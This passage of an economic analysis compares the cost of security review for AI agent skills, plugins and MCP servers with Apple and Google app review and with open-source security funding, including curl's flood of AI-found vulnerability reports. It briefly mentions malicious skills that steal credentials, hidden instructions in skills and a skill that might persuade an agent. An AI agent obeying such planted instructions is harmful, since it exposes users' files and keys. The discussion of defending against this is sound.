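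The language models would be the easiest to replace. Because SkillSpector is open source, OpenClaw could keep running it and pay only for the model behind it. The 293,000 yearly checks estimated earlier would cost about $47,000 at the 16 cents per skill that Yang and colleagues measured with GPT-5.4. AI-Infra-Guard with the cheaper Qwen3.6 could run the same number of checks for under $1,500, though it might make different mistakes.

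VirusTotal would be much harder to replace, because it pools the results of many antivirus engines. Koc and colleagues' figures imply that VirusTotal was the only scanner to flag at least 116 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict. ClawHub might have caught some of them in other ways, but without VirusTotal, OpenClaw would probably need to buy a commercial malware service, find a sponsor, or accept that more malware would get through.

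### Leaving the scan to somebody else

The official Model Context Protocol registry relies on package registries such as npm and PyPI to scan its servers' code, and on the marketplaces that copy its entries to add ratings or further checks. This avoids the cost of scanning the same code twice, provided that someone else does scan it.

A remote server may have no package for npm or PyPI to scan. In August 2026, about half of the registry's servers were available only as remote services, so any scan of those has to come from the marketplaces. The registry's maintainers say marketplaces "can" add security checks but don't require them to. A marketplace that copies the list without adding checks can therefore offer thousands of servers whose behaviour nobody has examined, even though their names have been verified.

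### Keeping up with changes

Anthropic can check plugins more thoroughly than remote servers because it can read a plugin's files. It scans every new version, and by default a staff member publishes each one that passes, perhaps after only a brief look. Reviewers can also let a plugin's later versions go live automatically. If one of those versions fails the security scan, all later ones wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. An organization can create only ten submissions a day, which limits how fast it can fill the queue.

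Connectors get less attention. Anthropic scans a new one for compliance with its policies and normally lists it as "Community". If a connector looks especially useful, Anthropic may later choose it for "Verified" review, in which staff test each tool. Anthropic still warns users that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

According to Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, developers can add or change a connector's tools without resubmitting it, and there is "no scheduled re-review". Yet in its directory policy, Anthropic promises "both initial and ongoing reviews". Both can be true if later reviews happen only when something prompts them, such as a complaint.

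OpenAI is stricter. It periodically fetches each server's list of tools and compares it with the published version. If Dana ran receipt-filer as a remote server and added a tool that exports receipts, Claude would pick up the tool the next time it connected, but ChatGPT users wouldn't get it until it had passed OpenAI's automated checks.

This comparison covers the tools' descriptions and settings, but not the code on Dana's server. OpenAI warns developers that it keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation". If the existing tool began copying receipts to another address while its description stayed the same, the comparison would show no difference.

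### Anthropic's scan for Enterprise customers

Companies also install skills that no directory lists, such as a folder that a consultant emails to Omar's accounting firm. On 6 August 2026, Anthropic launched a scan of skills uploaded to Claude, but only for Enterprise plans, according to its *Release notes*. It charges nothing extra for the scan, and has since turned it on by default for Enterprise customers who hadn't chosen a setting by 2 October.

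The release notes up to 12 November list no extension to other plans. On 23 November, Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reported that the limit still applied. Enterprise plans have a minimum of 20 seats, so a ten-person firm would have to pay for twice the seats it needs.

Anthropic scans every version of the plugins in its public directory, whichever plan the user has. Only the scan of uploaded files depends on the plan. Novaknown's further claim that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only for Enterprise customers is therefore too broad.

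Enterprise customers don't get that scan either if they use their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or have set up Claude to comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A hospital on an Enterprise plan could therefore have only its own staff to check what they upload. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that the scan doesn't cover skills uploaded through the company's programming interface.

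Anthropic doesn't explain on its help page why it limits the scan to Enterprise plans. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason. At 20 cents a scan, a small firm that uploaded 100 versions a year would cost Anthropic $20, and Anthropic reuses the result when somebody uploads the same skill again. It seems more likely that Anthropic limits the scan because security features help sell the more expensive plan. Novaknown compares this to the "SSO tax", the common practice of reserving single sign-on for the highest-priced plans. Single sign-on lets a company manage its employees' logins in one place.

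Anthropic could also stop checking its public directory without breaking its terms. Under those terms, it is "not obligated to monitor" listed software, although it may review or test the software at any time. Developers agree to cover Anthropic's costs from claims that arise from their software.

### Microsoft's scan of VS Code extensions

Novaknown contrasts Anthropic with Microsoft, which runs a marketplace of extensions for its code editor, VS Code. According to Novaknown, Microsoft scans every extension for malware, signs it when it is published, and, if Microsoft later blocks the extension, uninstalls it from users' machines. All users get these protections for free.

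Microsoft's public marketplace is closer to Anthropic's plugin directory than to its scan of private uploads, and the contrast with the directory is less sharp because scanning there also protects everyone. The main differences are signing, which Novaknown says Claude add-ons lack, and removal. When a developer delists a plugin, Anthropic says only that installed copies "may be removed". If the same holds for a plugin that Anthropic takes down as malicious, some users could go on running it.

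Microsoft's example suggests that a large company can afford to scan every component it lists without charging users. Its other products bring in enough money to pay for the scans, but open-source projects that run registries usually lack that revenue.

### Registries without a commission

A registry that takes no commission doesn't earn more as it adds listings. Anthropic tells connector developers that listing is free and always will be. OpenAI lets plugins sell physical goods, but not subscriptions, digital content or credits, so Dana couldn't sell receipt-filer through one. ClawHub's skills are free. None of the three would earn anything from a skill like hers.

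At 20 cents per language-model review, with one initial check and 2.37 re-checks, a new listing costs about 67 cents to check in its first year. Another 100,000 listings would cost about $67,000 and bring in no revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay from subscriptions, but that income depends on how many customers they have. If listings double while the number of customers stays the same, the money available per listing halves.

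A commission would only partly solve this, because the income depends on sales, and a store can add thousands of listings that hardly anyone buys. Microsoft and Google, whose cloud marketplaces now sell AI agents to companies, both cut their standard marketplace fee from 20% to 3% in 2021. At 3%, a $5 skill with 1,000 buyers would earn the store $150, enough for a year of automated checks and two hours of a reviewer's time. With four buyers it would earn 60 cents, which wouldn't cover the automated checks.

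### Who does the rest of the work?

Developers do some of the checking before they submit anything. For a plugin with a remote server, OpenAI requires five test cases that should work, three that shouldn't, a recorded demonstration and, if users have to log in, a working demo account. If preparing this took Dana a day, her time would be worth $480, about 23 times what it cost her to make receipt-filer. The preparation saves OpenAI's reviewers time, but they learn more from it about whether the plugin works than whether it is safe, since Dana writes the tests herself.

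The company that installs a component has much more to do. In its guide for businesses, Anthropic asks them to read every file in a skill, run its scripts in a sandbox, and search for hidden instructions and network connections. It says someone other than the skill's author should do the review, and every update needs another full review. Anthropic advises Enterprise customers to do all this even with the scan turned on.

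A firm with 20 skills would spend $1,200 in total, or $60 per skill, to review each for an hour. If authors updated their skills at the rate seen on ClawHub, at least 0.86 times a year, reviewing the updates would cost at least another $1,030 or so a year. If 1,000 firms each reviewed receipt-filer, they would spend $60,000 on a review that a marketplace could have done once for $60.

Some firms can't easily do this work even if they are willing to pay. According to Novaknown, administrators on Anthropic's Team plan can see the names of skills employees create, but not the files. An administrator at Omar's firm would have to ask each colleague for copies. The firm could instead turn off skill creation for everyone at no cost, but that would also remove the skills people find useful.

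Security companies such as Koi run some checks at their own expense. But they choose what to examine, and they gain the most publicity from auditing a registry that is already in the news, so a small registry can't count on them to audit it.

When all these checks fail, the victims bear the cost. The people behind the ClawHub campaign were very unlikely to compensate anyone, and a developer's promise to indemnify Anthropic doesn't cover users' losses. If Omar had installed one of those skills, he would have had to replace every password and access key on his computer. If that took five hours, he would lose $300 worth of time, even if the thieves never used what they took. A registry could use a language model to review 1,500 skills for the same $300.

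## How do app stores pay for review, and what happens when submissions surge?

Apple and Google review both free and paid apps, and they fund this with commissions, which most agent marketplaces don't earn. Apple's App Store is better documented than Google's because a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought many of Apple's internal numbers into court in 2021. As software has become quicker to write, Apple's review system has had to handle more submissions, and by October 2026 it was handling more than twice as many a week as in 2025.

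### Who pays for the review of a free app?

Developers pay Apple $99 a year to publish. Apple also takes a commission on paid apps and on digital goods sold inside apps. At the time of the trial, the commission was normally 30%, or 15% for developers earning less than $1 million a year. Apple (2021) stated in its proposed findings for the court that it had never charged a commission on free downloads, physical goods or advertising.

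If Dana turned receipt-filer into a free iPhone app, Apple would get only her $99 fee. If a reviewer's time cost $60 an hour and each review took 12 minutes, a review would cost $12, so the fee would cover eight submissions. Reviewing weekly updates would cost Apple $624 a year. But if Dana sold the app to 1,000 people for $5 each, a 15% commission would bring in $750, enough to review all 52 versions.

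Other developers' customers cover the shortfall on free apps, and most of that money comes from games. In 2016, games accounted for about a third of downloads but 81% of customer spending in the store. In one quarter of 2017, fewer than one account in 200 produced more than half of all spending, while 81.4% of accounts spent nothing. The judge in the Epic case said that game developers paying 30% appeared to be subsidizing most other developers.

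### What does review cost Apple?

Apple told the court that it spends money on manual reviewers and on engineers who investigate apps, but it blacked out the amount in the public copy of its filing. Apple put the number of reviewers at "close to 500". 9to5Mac's *App Store review process has over 500 human experts* reports testimony from Trystan Kosmynka, one of the heads of App Review, that over 500 people reviewed about 100,000 apps a week.

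If 500 people each work 40 hours a week, they have an average of 12 minutes for each of 100,000 weekly submissions. At $60 an hour, they cost about $62 million a year, not counting engineers, tools or overheads. Review times vary. Asked about updates, Kosmynka said that "some take hours, some up to a minute", according to AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station*. Before a person sees an app, software checks it for forbidden functions and similarities to existing apps.

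Apple could easily have afforded to spend more on review. An expert witness for Epic calculated that the App Store's operating margin was over 75% in both 2018 and 2019, which would mean that all the store's costs, including review, took less than a quarter of its revenue. Apple objected that it doesn't keep profit and loss accounts for individual divisions, but the judge accepted the estimate, partly because Apple's internal documents gave similar results. Nobody disputed that Apple had chosen its 30% commission rate without analyzing what the store cost to run.

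The parties disagreed about what the reviewers achieve. Epic Games (2021) called the process "cursory" and argued that Apple had been slow to adopt automated tools. The judge agreed that review was imperfect but found that human reviewers added something useful. They check that an app matches its description and that the access it requests makes sense, so they may reject a tic-tac-toe game that asks for health data. ClawHub uses a language model to run a similar check on skills.

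Since the trial, courts have challenged the commission that pays for app review. In October 2025, a British tribunal ruled in a class action led by Rachael Kent that the commission was excessive and unfair (Monckton Chambers, *Class action on App Store succeeds against Apple*, 2025). In the United States, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Apple currently collects nothing when an app sends customers to pay on the web, and a lower court is due to set a rate tied more closely to Apple's costs. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear one question in that dispute and will probably decide it in 2027.

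Apple's margins on the App Store are high enough that a lower commission wouldn't force it to cut review. But it would give Apple a reason to look for income elsewhere, and it may already be doing so. Mobilegamer.biz's *New App Store boss Eddy Cue wants to ‘squeeze additional revenue’* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Apple's new leadership wants to raise the store's margins.

### How large is the surge?

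The number of submissions hardly changed for several years. Developers submitted 5.2 million apps and updates in 2017, according to Cult of Mac, and 4.8 million in 2019. The total passed 7.7 million in 2024, and Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives 9,100,620 for 2025. The two figures for 2026 come from Apple's statements to the press in April and October, each covering the previous 12 weeks. The last column shows how long 500 reviewers working 40 hours a week could spend on each submission.

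| Period | Submissions a week | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 100,000 | 12 |
| 2019 | 92,000 | 13 |
| 2024 | 148,000 | 8 |
| 2025 | 175,000 | 7 |
| 12 weeks to April 2026 | over 200,000 | under 6 |
| 12 weeks to October 2026 | 378,000 | 3 |

The three-minute estimate is based on Apple having as many reviewers as it did in 2021. Apple may well have hired more, but it didn't give a number in its October statement. To review each of 378,000 submissions for 12 minutes, it would need about 1,890 reviewers, who would cost $236 million a year. That is a lot of people to find and train, but the cost is little more than 1% of what Apple spent on research and development in 2020. During the trial, Apple suggested that full review might not scale if it had to cover apps distributed outside the store. The judge replied that this depended on how much Apple chose to spend and how many reviewers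 it could find.

Apple rejected 23% of submissions in 2025 (2,093,244), down from 36% in 2019. The rate may have fallen because developers are submitting better apps, because routine updates make up more of the total, or because reviewers are looking less closely, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to tell which. Nearly two-thirds of the rejected submissions broke Apple's performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features, so much of the work is finding apps that don't function properly.

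New apps probably need more attention than updates. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company rejected over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates in 2025. Updates made up 60% of reviews, according to documents from the trial. If that share still held in 2025, Apple rejected about a third of new apps and 15% of updates.

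### Is AI the cause?

Apple wrote in May 2026 that "powerful AI development tools drive a surge in app submissions". The timing fits this explanation. The number of new apps fell by 46% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000, as AI coding tools spread. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* reports these figures in its summary of an investigation by The Information, which used data from the research company Sensor Tower.

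But nobody has published a count of AI-written apps in the store, and The Information acknowledged that such a count would be difficult. AI could also increase submissions by letting people who can't program make apps, helping professionals publish more often, and making it easy to resubmit a rejected app after a quick change. AI probably caused most of the rise, but it's unclear how much of it came from newcomers.

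Resubmissions can be expensive for a store. Caddora's *17 App Store and Google Play rejections in three months* (2026) is the log of one developer who builds apps with AI coding tools. Between late August and late November, the App Store rejected the developer's apps 13 times, 12 of them after a review. If each review took 12 minutes, those 12 would have cost Apple $144, more than the developer's annual fee. More than half of the 13 rejections concerned the name, text or pictures in the store listing, which a program could probably check before human review.

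### Apple's response

In Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026), Apple says it now reviews updates to existing apps first, uses more automation, and has strengthened its detection of abuse. It says it has also added safeguards against developers who resubmit rejected apps without fixing the problems. Apple says reviews took 1.5 days on average, and 14 hours for minor updates, though some new apps take longer because they need more scrutiny.

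Several small and mid-sized game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that they were waiting weeks for Apple to review their apps. One had five apps in the queue for over a week, though Google had approved all five within 24 hours. The studios stayed anonymous to protect their relationships with Apple, so outsiders can't check their accounts, but other developers describe similar delays. Birchler (2026) says in *App review needs a reboot* that his reviews take anywhere from a couple of hours to a couple of weeks, and that he can't tell whether a slow one has gone wrong.

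Apple and the developers can both be right. If nine out of ten submissions took half a day and the tenth took 10.5 days, the average would still be 1.5 days. An app that Apple rejects twice and then approves may also count as three quick reviews, even though its developer waited for all three.

Giving updates priority also shifts nearly all the delay to new apps. Suppose Apple could review 360,000 of the 378,000 submissions that arrive each week. If 60% were updates and reviewers dealt with those first, the 18,000 left over each week would all be new apps. After ten weeks, a new app would wait more than nine days, while updates would still have no backlog. One studio with a five-year-old game told Mobilegamer.biz that its updates were taking no longer than before.

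Reviewing updates before new apps makes sense in many ways, because updates often fix faults in apps that people already use, while a new app has no users to inconvenience. But an update can also make an approved app harmful, so a store that speeds updates through has to be good at spotting suspicious ones. Apple says it uses AI to flag potentially problematic changes.

### Why hasn't Google Play slowed down?

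The studios that complained about Apple said Google's review times had stayed about the same, possibly because Google depends less on human reviewers. In its court filing, Apple said that Google started with no review, then added automated review and later human reviewers. Apple was describing a competitor, but if its account is right, Google built its system around automated review.

Google also requires some developers to test their apps before release. Caddora's developer couldn't publish from a personal account until 12 testers had stayed in a closed test for 14 days. If each tester spent ten minutes on the app, that would be two hours of work, worth $120, that Google didn't have to pay for. The rule also limits how quickly people with personal accounts can publish AI-written apps. They still wait two weeks, but they do so before their apps enter the review queue. Nobody has shown that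 the rule is why Google has kept up with submissions, and it wouldn't explain the experience of established studios with company accounts.

### What review misses

In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had changed after approval to commit fraud. A typical one might pass review as a calculator or a puzzle game. That is equivalent to 2.7% of the 2.17 million apps in the store, and it includes only the apps Apple caught.

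Longer reviews wouldn't necessarily have stopped scam apps. Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, points out that many apps get their content and features from servers their developers control, so an app can behave differently the day after a reviewer approves it. Remote MCP servers have the same weakness. Friedman also links to reports of scam apps that passed review, including an imitation of the password manager LastPass.

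Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review, testified that it made errors in around 15% of cases in 2015. The judge considered that rate relatively small. At the same rate, 378,000 submissions a week would lead to about 57,000 errors, but the figure is more than a decade old, and Apple has changed its tools since.

Review also rejects apps that should pass. One studio boss told Mobilegamer.biz about seemingly automated rejections based on wrong conclusions, and about games flagged as copies because they used common game mechanics. In November 2026, another developer said that Apple had rejected an update over subscriptions that had been in the app unchanged for more than two years. These are individual complaints, and Apple's statistics don't show how common such mistakes are. Appeals are a poor guide because developers appealed fewer than 1% of rejections, according to Kosmynka's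 testimony. Changing the app and resubmitting it is usually easier than appealing, but it adds to the queue.

### Should developers pay for each review?

In November 2026, Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, predicted that Apple would start charging for reviews (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing*). He expected that a first submission would stay free, each app would get perhaps four updates a year, and developers with a special status might get twelve. Developers could also pay for a faster review. Shoemaker says his team more than once discussed charging, but Apple has announced no such plan.

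A submission fee would make developers pay the costs they impose. At the current volume, a $12 fee would raise $236 million a year, enough to pay the 1,890 reviewers needed to spend 12 minutes on each submission. Actual income would be lower because the fee would reduce the volume. Someone with 1,000 AI-written apps, for example, would have to pay $12,000 to submit them all, so many of those apps would never be submitted.

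Honest developers would publish less often too. If Dana had only four free updates a year, she might save up her fixes, and a fault could stay on users' phones for three months. A developer who commented on Tsai's post objected that any fee would make free updates lose money, and would pay for a review the developer didn't want. Apple could exempt security fixes, but then it would have to check that they really were security fixes.

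Paying for a faster review only moves one developer ahead of another, unless Apple spends the money on more reviewers.

### Should proven developers get less review?

Friedman would instead let developers with a long record of approved apps publish updates immediately. Apple could review those updates afterwards and give the developer a deadline to fix any minor breach of the rules while the app stayed available. It could still remove anything harmful at once. Friedman notes that Apple already has a lighter process for Mac apps distributed outside its store, an automatic scan that usually finishes within minutes.

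Reviewing updates after release would shorten the wait, but each review would take just as long. To save work, Apple would have to skip some reviews. If half of all updates came from trusted developers and Apple reviewed one in ten of those, it would have about 276,000 submissions to review each week instead of 378,000. With that load, 500 reviewers could spend 4.3 minutes on each submission instead of 3.2, which is a useful gain but still far below 12 minutes.

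Trusted status would also be worth stealing or buying. Friedman describes how popular browser extensions have been sold to new owners who then released harmful updates. He proposes attaching trust to the developer and cancelling it when an app changes hands. That would help when a sale is disclosed, but a buyer could secretly take over the developer's whole company or account.

Some developers who commented on Tsai's post had other objections. One feared that small developers would never qualify, and another expected Apple to run the program badly. The first concern matters more in a surge, because newcomers would be competing for whatever review time is left. But they would also benefit from any time reviewers saved on established apps.

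### What carries over to agent components?

Agent marketplaces face a similar rise in volume, but a free skill earns them no commission. They also have less control over what happens after installation. An iPhone's operating system confines each app to its own area, asks the user before giving access to data such as photos, and refuses code without a recognized signature. If a reviewer missed a hidden instruction in Dana's iPhone app, the app still couldn't read Omar's other files without permission, whereas a script in a skill often could. Because a missed fault can do more damage in a skill, a three-minute review that is adequate for an iPhone app may be too shallow.

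The operating system doesn't remove the need for review, because a convincing app can persuade people to grant it access. The judge gave this as a main reason for having human reviewers. Agents add another risk, since a harmful skill might persuade the agent instead of the user.

Charging for each review would be difficult for a registry such as ClawHub, because developers can reach users without it. In most countries, iPhone developers who want to sell ordinary apps have to go through Apple. If ClawHub charged Dana $12 per version, she could put receipt-filer on GitHub for free, and sites that index GitHub might list it without the checks ClawHub runs today. A fee might work better for a directory whose customers will only use components it has approved.

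Lighter review for proven developers would be easier to copy. Anthropic already lets its reviewers set a plugin's later versions to go live automatically after a scan. But most publishers of agent components don't have the decade of approved updates that Friedman has in mind, and an account with even a modest record would attract attackers.

Registries can use a language model for much of the work of comparing a skill's description with its behaviour, though it still leaves many doubtful cases. The App Store did not have this advantage in 2021, when the judge accepted that only a person could make that comparison for apps. Having people do the 293,000 checks a year calculated earlier for ClawHub would cost about $879,000 at three minutes each, or 15 times as much as using a language model at 20 cents each.

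## Who pays for the security of free open-source components?

Open-source software is the closest precedent for agent components. Anyone may copy the code for free, and registries such as npm and PyPI distribute packages from almost anyone with an account, with little review before publication. Volunteers maintain much of the code. The money for security comes from donors, companies that employ maintainers, and customers who buy support. Donations are small relative to the number of packages, and most of the money goes to a few widely used projects.

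### The donors and their sums

The best-known specialist fund is Alpha-Omega, which Google and Microsoft started with $5 million in February 2022, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. It works with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Alpha-Omega granted nearly $6 million in 2024, and it put $5.8 million into 14 critical projects in 2025, according to OpenSSF (2026).

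AI companies joined the donors in March 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together with Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google and Microsoft, gave $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage (Linux Foundation, 2026). At Alpha-Omega's 2025 rate of spending, the money would last about two years.

Some governments pay too. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022, had put more than €20 million into about 60 projects by the end of 2024. It pays for general maintenance as well as security.

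Companies spend more on their own staff and products than they donate. In an informal poll reported by the Linux Foundation in 2022, OpenSSF's members said they spent over $110 million on open-source security and employed nearly 100 full-time staff for it. That is over $1.1 million per employee, so either most of the money went to other things or the poll was very rough.

The largest sum is a commercial investment of $5 billion, which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed in May 2026 to Project Lightwell, along with more than 20,000 engineers. Companies buy tested fixes by subscription, and Red Hat says it will share fixes with the original projects. IBM uses more than 62,000 open-source packages and claims deep expertise in over 10,000, so even this project starts with a small share of the packages in the registries.

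### How much is that per package?

npm lists more than 3 million packages and PyPI several hundred thousand. The table spreads each sum over a round 4 million.

| Source of money | Sum | Per package |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega's grants in 2025 | $5.8 million | $1.45 |
| AI and cloud companies' gift, March 2026 | $12.5 million | $3.13 |
| OpenSSF members' own spending, 2022 poll | $110 million | $27.50 |

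At $60 an hour, $1.45 buys 87 seconds of a reviewer's time, and $27.50 buys 27.5 minutes. The number of packages is also growing faster. PyPI added 130,000 in 2025 and nearly 900 a day in 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026). At that rate it would add about 330,000 in a year, two and a half times as many as in 2025.

The sums look even smaller compared with what the software is worth. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that writing the most widely used open-source software would cost $4.15 billion if it were done once, and $8.8 trillion if every company that uses it had to write its own copy. The $110 million from the poll is 2.7% of the first figure and about 1/80,000 of the second.

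The second estimate is about 2,100 times the first, which gives an idea of how many users share each piece of software and can wait for somebody else to pay. Neither estimate shows how much security spending would be worthwhile, because a check prevents only some losses.

### A few projects get staff, and the rest get tools

Alpha-Omega's name comes from its original plan. "Alpha" would work closely with the most critical projects, and "Omega" would run automated analysis on at least 10,000 others. The 14 projects funded in 2025 received $414,000 each on average. Several grants go to organizations that look after a whole programming language or family of projects, so the funding benefits far more than 14 packages. For example, Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) describes work on a safer release system for the Apache Software Foundation's projects and on Node.js's permission system.

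Since May 2026, Alpha-Omega has also paid for security engineers who work inside open-source organizations. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* lists 26 of them across 11 organizations and communities. Based on two-week surveys, they are projected to validate, sort or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or 11 per engineer per week. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, that is about $360 per finding.

These engineers start with the most important packages too. The one at the Rust Foundation began by scanning just over 200 of the roughly 200,000 packages in the Rust registry, a count coverage of about 0.1%. Use coverage is certainly much higher, because popular packages account for most downloads and many other packages depend on them.

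Everyone else gets shared tools, such as free scanners, signing services and two-factor login. PyPI has required two-factor login from all publishers since the start of 2024. This makes it harder for an attacker to take over an account with a stolen password, and each additional package costs almost nothing to protect. But nobody examines the code, so a dishonest publisher can still upload malware.

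Funders also pay for one-off audits, many of them arranged by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF). OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* lists 24 published audits, work for almost 50 projects, and 231 findings that affect security. That is about ten findings per audit if they all came from the published audits, or about five per project if they came from all the work. Funders rarely publish prices, but if each audit took 30 days at the $2,000 a day assumed earlier, the 24 would cost $1.44 million, or about $6,200 per finding.

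### How AI changed curl's workload

The clearest record of how AI affects an open-source project comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg founded it almost 30 years ago and still leads its development.

In September 2025 curl had a security team of seven and received three or four reports a week. Assessing one took several hours to several days and usually involved several people (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*).

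The curl project then paid rewards for valid reports, a scheme known as a bug bounty. During 2025, people hoping for a reward sent in more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one with a made-up function, crash and debugging session. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards. It also left HackerOne, the site that handled its reports, but returned on 1 March, still without rewards, according to *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026).

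By then the reports had changed. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog daniel.haxx.se, says that worthless reports had stopped being a problem by April, and that 15 to 16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024. But the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. Ending the rewards may have helped improve the quality of reports, but better AI models probably mattered more. When Stenberg asked other projects informally, people from Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and more than 20 others said they had seen the same trend.

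The volume of reports kept rising. In May, curl received more than one a day, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). For several days in October, it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

Suppose each report takes five hours of work in total. The 2025 rate would have required about 18 hours a week, less than half of one person's job. Ten reports a day would require 350 hours, or nearly nine full-time people, which is more than the whole security team. At $60 an hour, a report costs $300 to assess. If 15% of reports are real, curl spends $2,000 for each vulnerability it confirms. The person who sends the report spends much less. Stenberg says building a working demonstration of a flaw used to be complicated and now takes "a prompt or two".

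The work does make curl safer. The project confirmed at least 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), compared with only 188 published in its entire history up to May. Most were minor, but the project moved its October release forward by a few weeks because of one that Stenberg called "rather significant" in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

### When the scan is free

AI companies and security firms have also scanned curl's code at their own expense. Here is what the maintainers made of the results.

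| Scan | Issues reported | Maintainers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and Aisle, 2025 | 809 possible problems | About 15% real problems, mostly bugs |
| Anthropic's Mythos model, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 bug, 3 false alarms |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 vulnerability when last reported |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 bugs, 4 false alarms |

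The first row comes from Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, and the third from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The last comes from Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

OSS Scanner is a free service for critical open-source projects, and its 45 reports arrived in a single email. The scanner is good at finding faults, since 41 of the reports identified something worth fixing, but it is much worse at judging whether a fault endangers anyone. It rated one report as medium severity and the rest as low, and the maintainers decided that 36 were ordinary bugs. One report was backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

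At five hours per report, assessing all 45 would take 225 hours, worth $13,500, though the simple ones probably took less time. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Nearly two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unresolved. Stenberg writes that the curl project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial, though he also thinks other people would have found and reported the same flaws.

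### Can maintainers ignore the reports?

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that maintainers owe people who report vulnerabilities less than they used to. He once led the security team for the Go programming language and taught new members that a private report deserved a prompt answer, because the researcher was offering rare insight and keeping it secret from attackers. Now maintainers and attackers can both get similar findings from a language model. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger's report doesn't help much with that.

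In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) thinks curl still has to deal with every report, because many are accurate and ignoring a real flaw would leave users exposed. The project has no legal duty to fix anything, but some of its developers sell support contracts that promise secure releases. Refusing to recognize minor vulnerabilities wouldn't get rid of them either, because if curl declines to give a real one a CVE number, the standard public identifier, someone else can do so on appeal.

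The two positions overlap, because under both someone still has to sort the findings. Valsorda wants maintainers to stop treating outside reports as favours and run the models themselves. Stenberg's team has chosen to share the sorting. Since 26 October, curl has required people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit those flaws and that each report still takes as much work.

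Other projects are under similar pressure. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same tools kept reporting the same flaws. Across all software, Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* counts 88,601 published vulnerabilities by 29 October 2026, up 125% on a year earlier.

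Donors can help more by sorting the findings before they send them. In a pilot project, GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Drupal, a system for building websites, had funded engineers to support its volunteer security team when AI-assisted discoveries surged. According to Alpha-Omega, Drupal issued 256 advisories from June to October 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years.

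In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a shared response team that aims to give maintainers one place to coordinate reports and fixes. Akrites will also maintain critical packages that have no active maintainer. Endor Labs, a founding member, says that fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated vulnerabilities found in recent months have been patched. Endor Labs sells security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but curl's backlog also suggests that fixes lag well behind discoveries.

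### The registries ask their biggest users to pay

In September 2025, the organizations behind PyPI, Maven Central (for Java), crates.io (for Rust) and several other services published an open letter asking commercial users to contribute. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025) reproduces it. According to the letter, a few organizations cover most of the cost, while companies run automated systems that repeatedly download the same packages without paying. Demand on many registries is growing exponentially, but sponsor support grows linearly at best.

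The letter proposed partnerships in which companies pay according to use, faster or more reliable service for large paying customers, and paid extras such as usage statistics. Individuals would keep free access. Alpha-Omega, which has funded security staff and audits at registries, endorsed the letter and wants registries to support themselves financially.

So far, the main result has been a working group that the registries formed under the Linux Foundation to develop funding plans. Some registries have also introduced new arrangements of their own. In May 2026, OpenSSF still described registries as running mainly on donated infrastructure, small paid teams and unpaid volunteers. It put the cost at "millions of dollars per year" without giving a budget for each registry.

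The cost of running the registries would be tiny per download. The registries expect to serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026. If running all the registries cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), a charge of $5 per million downloads would cover it. A company that downloaded a billion packages would pay $5,000.

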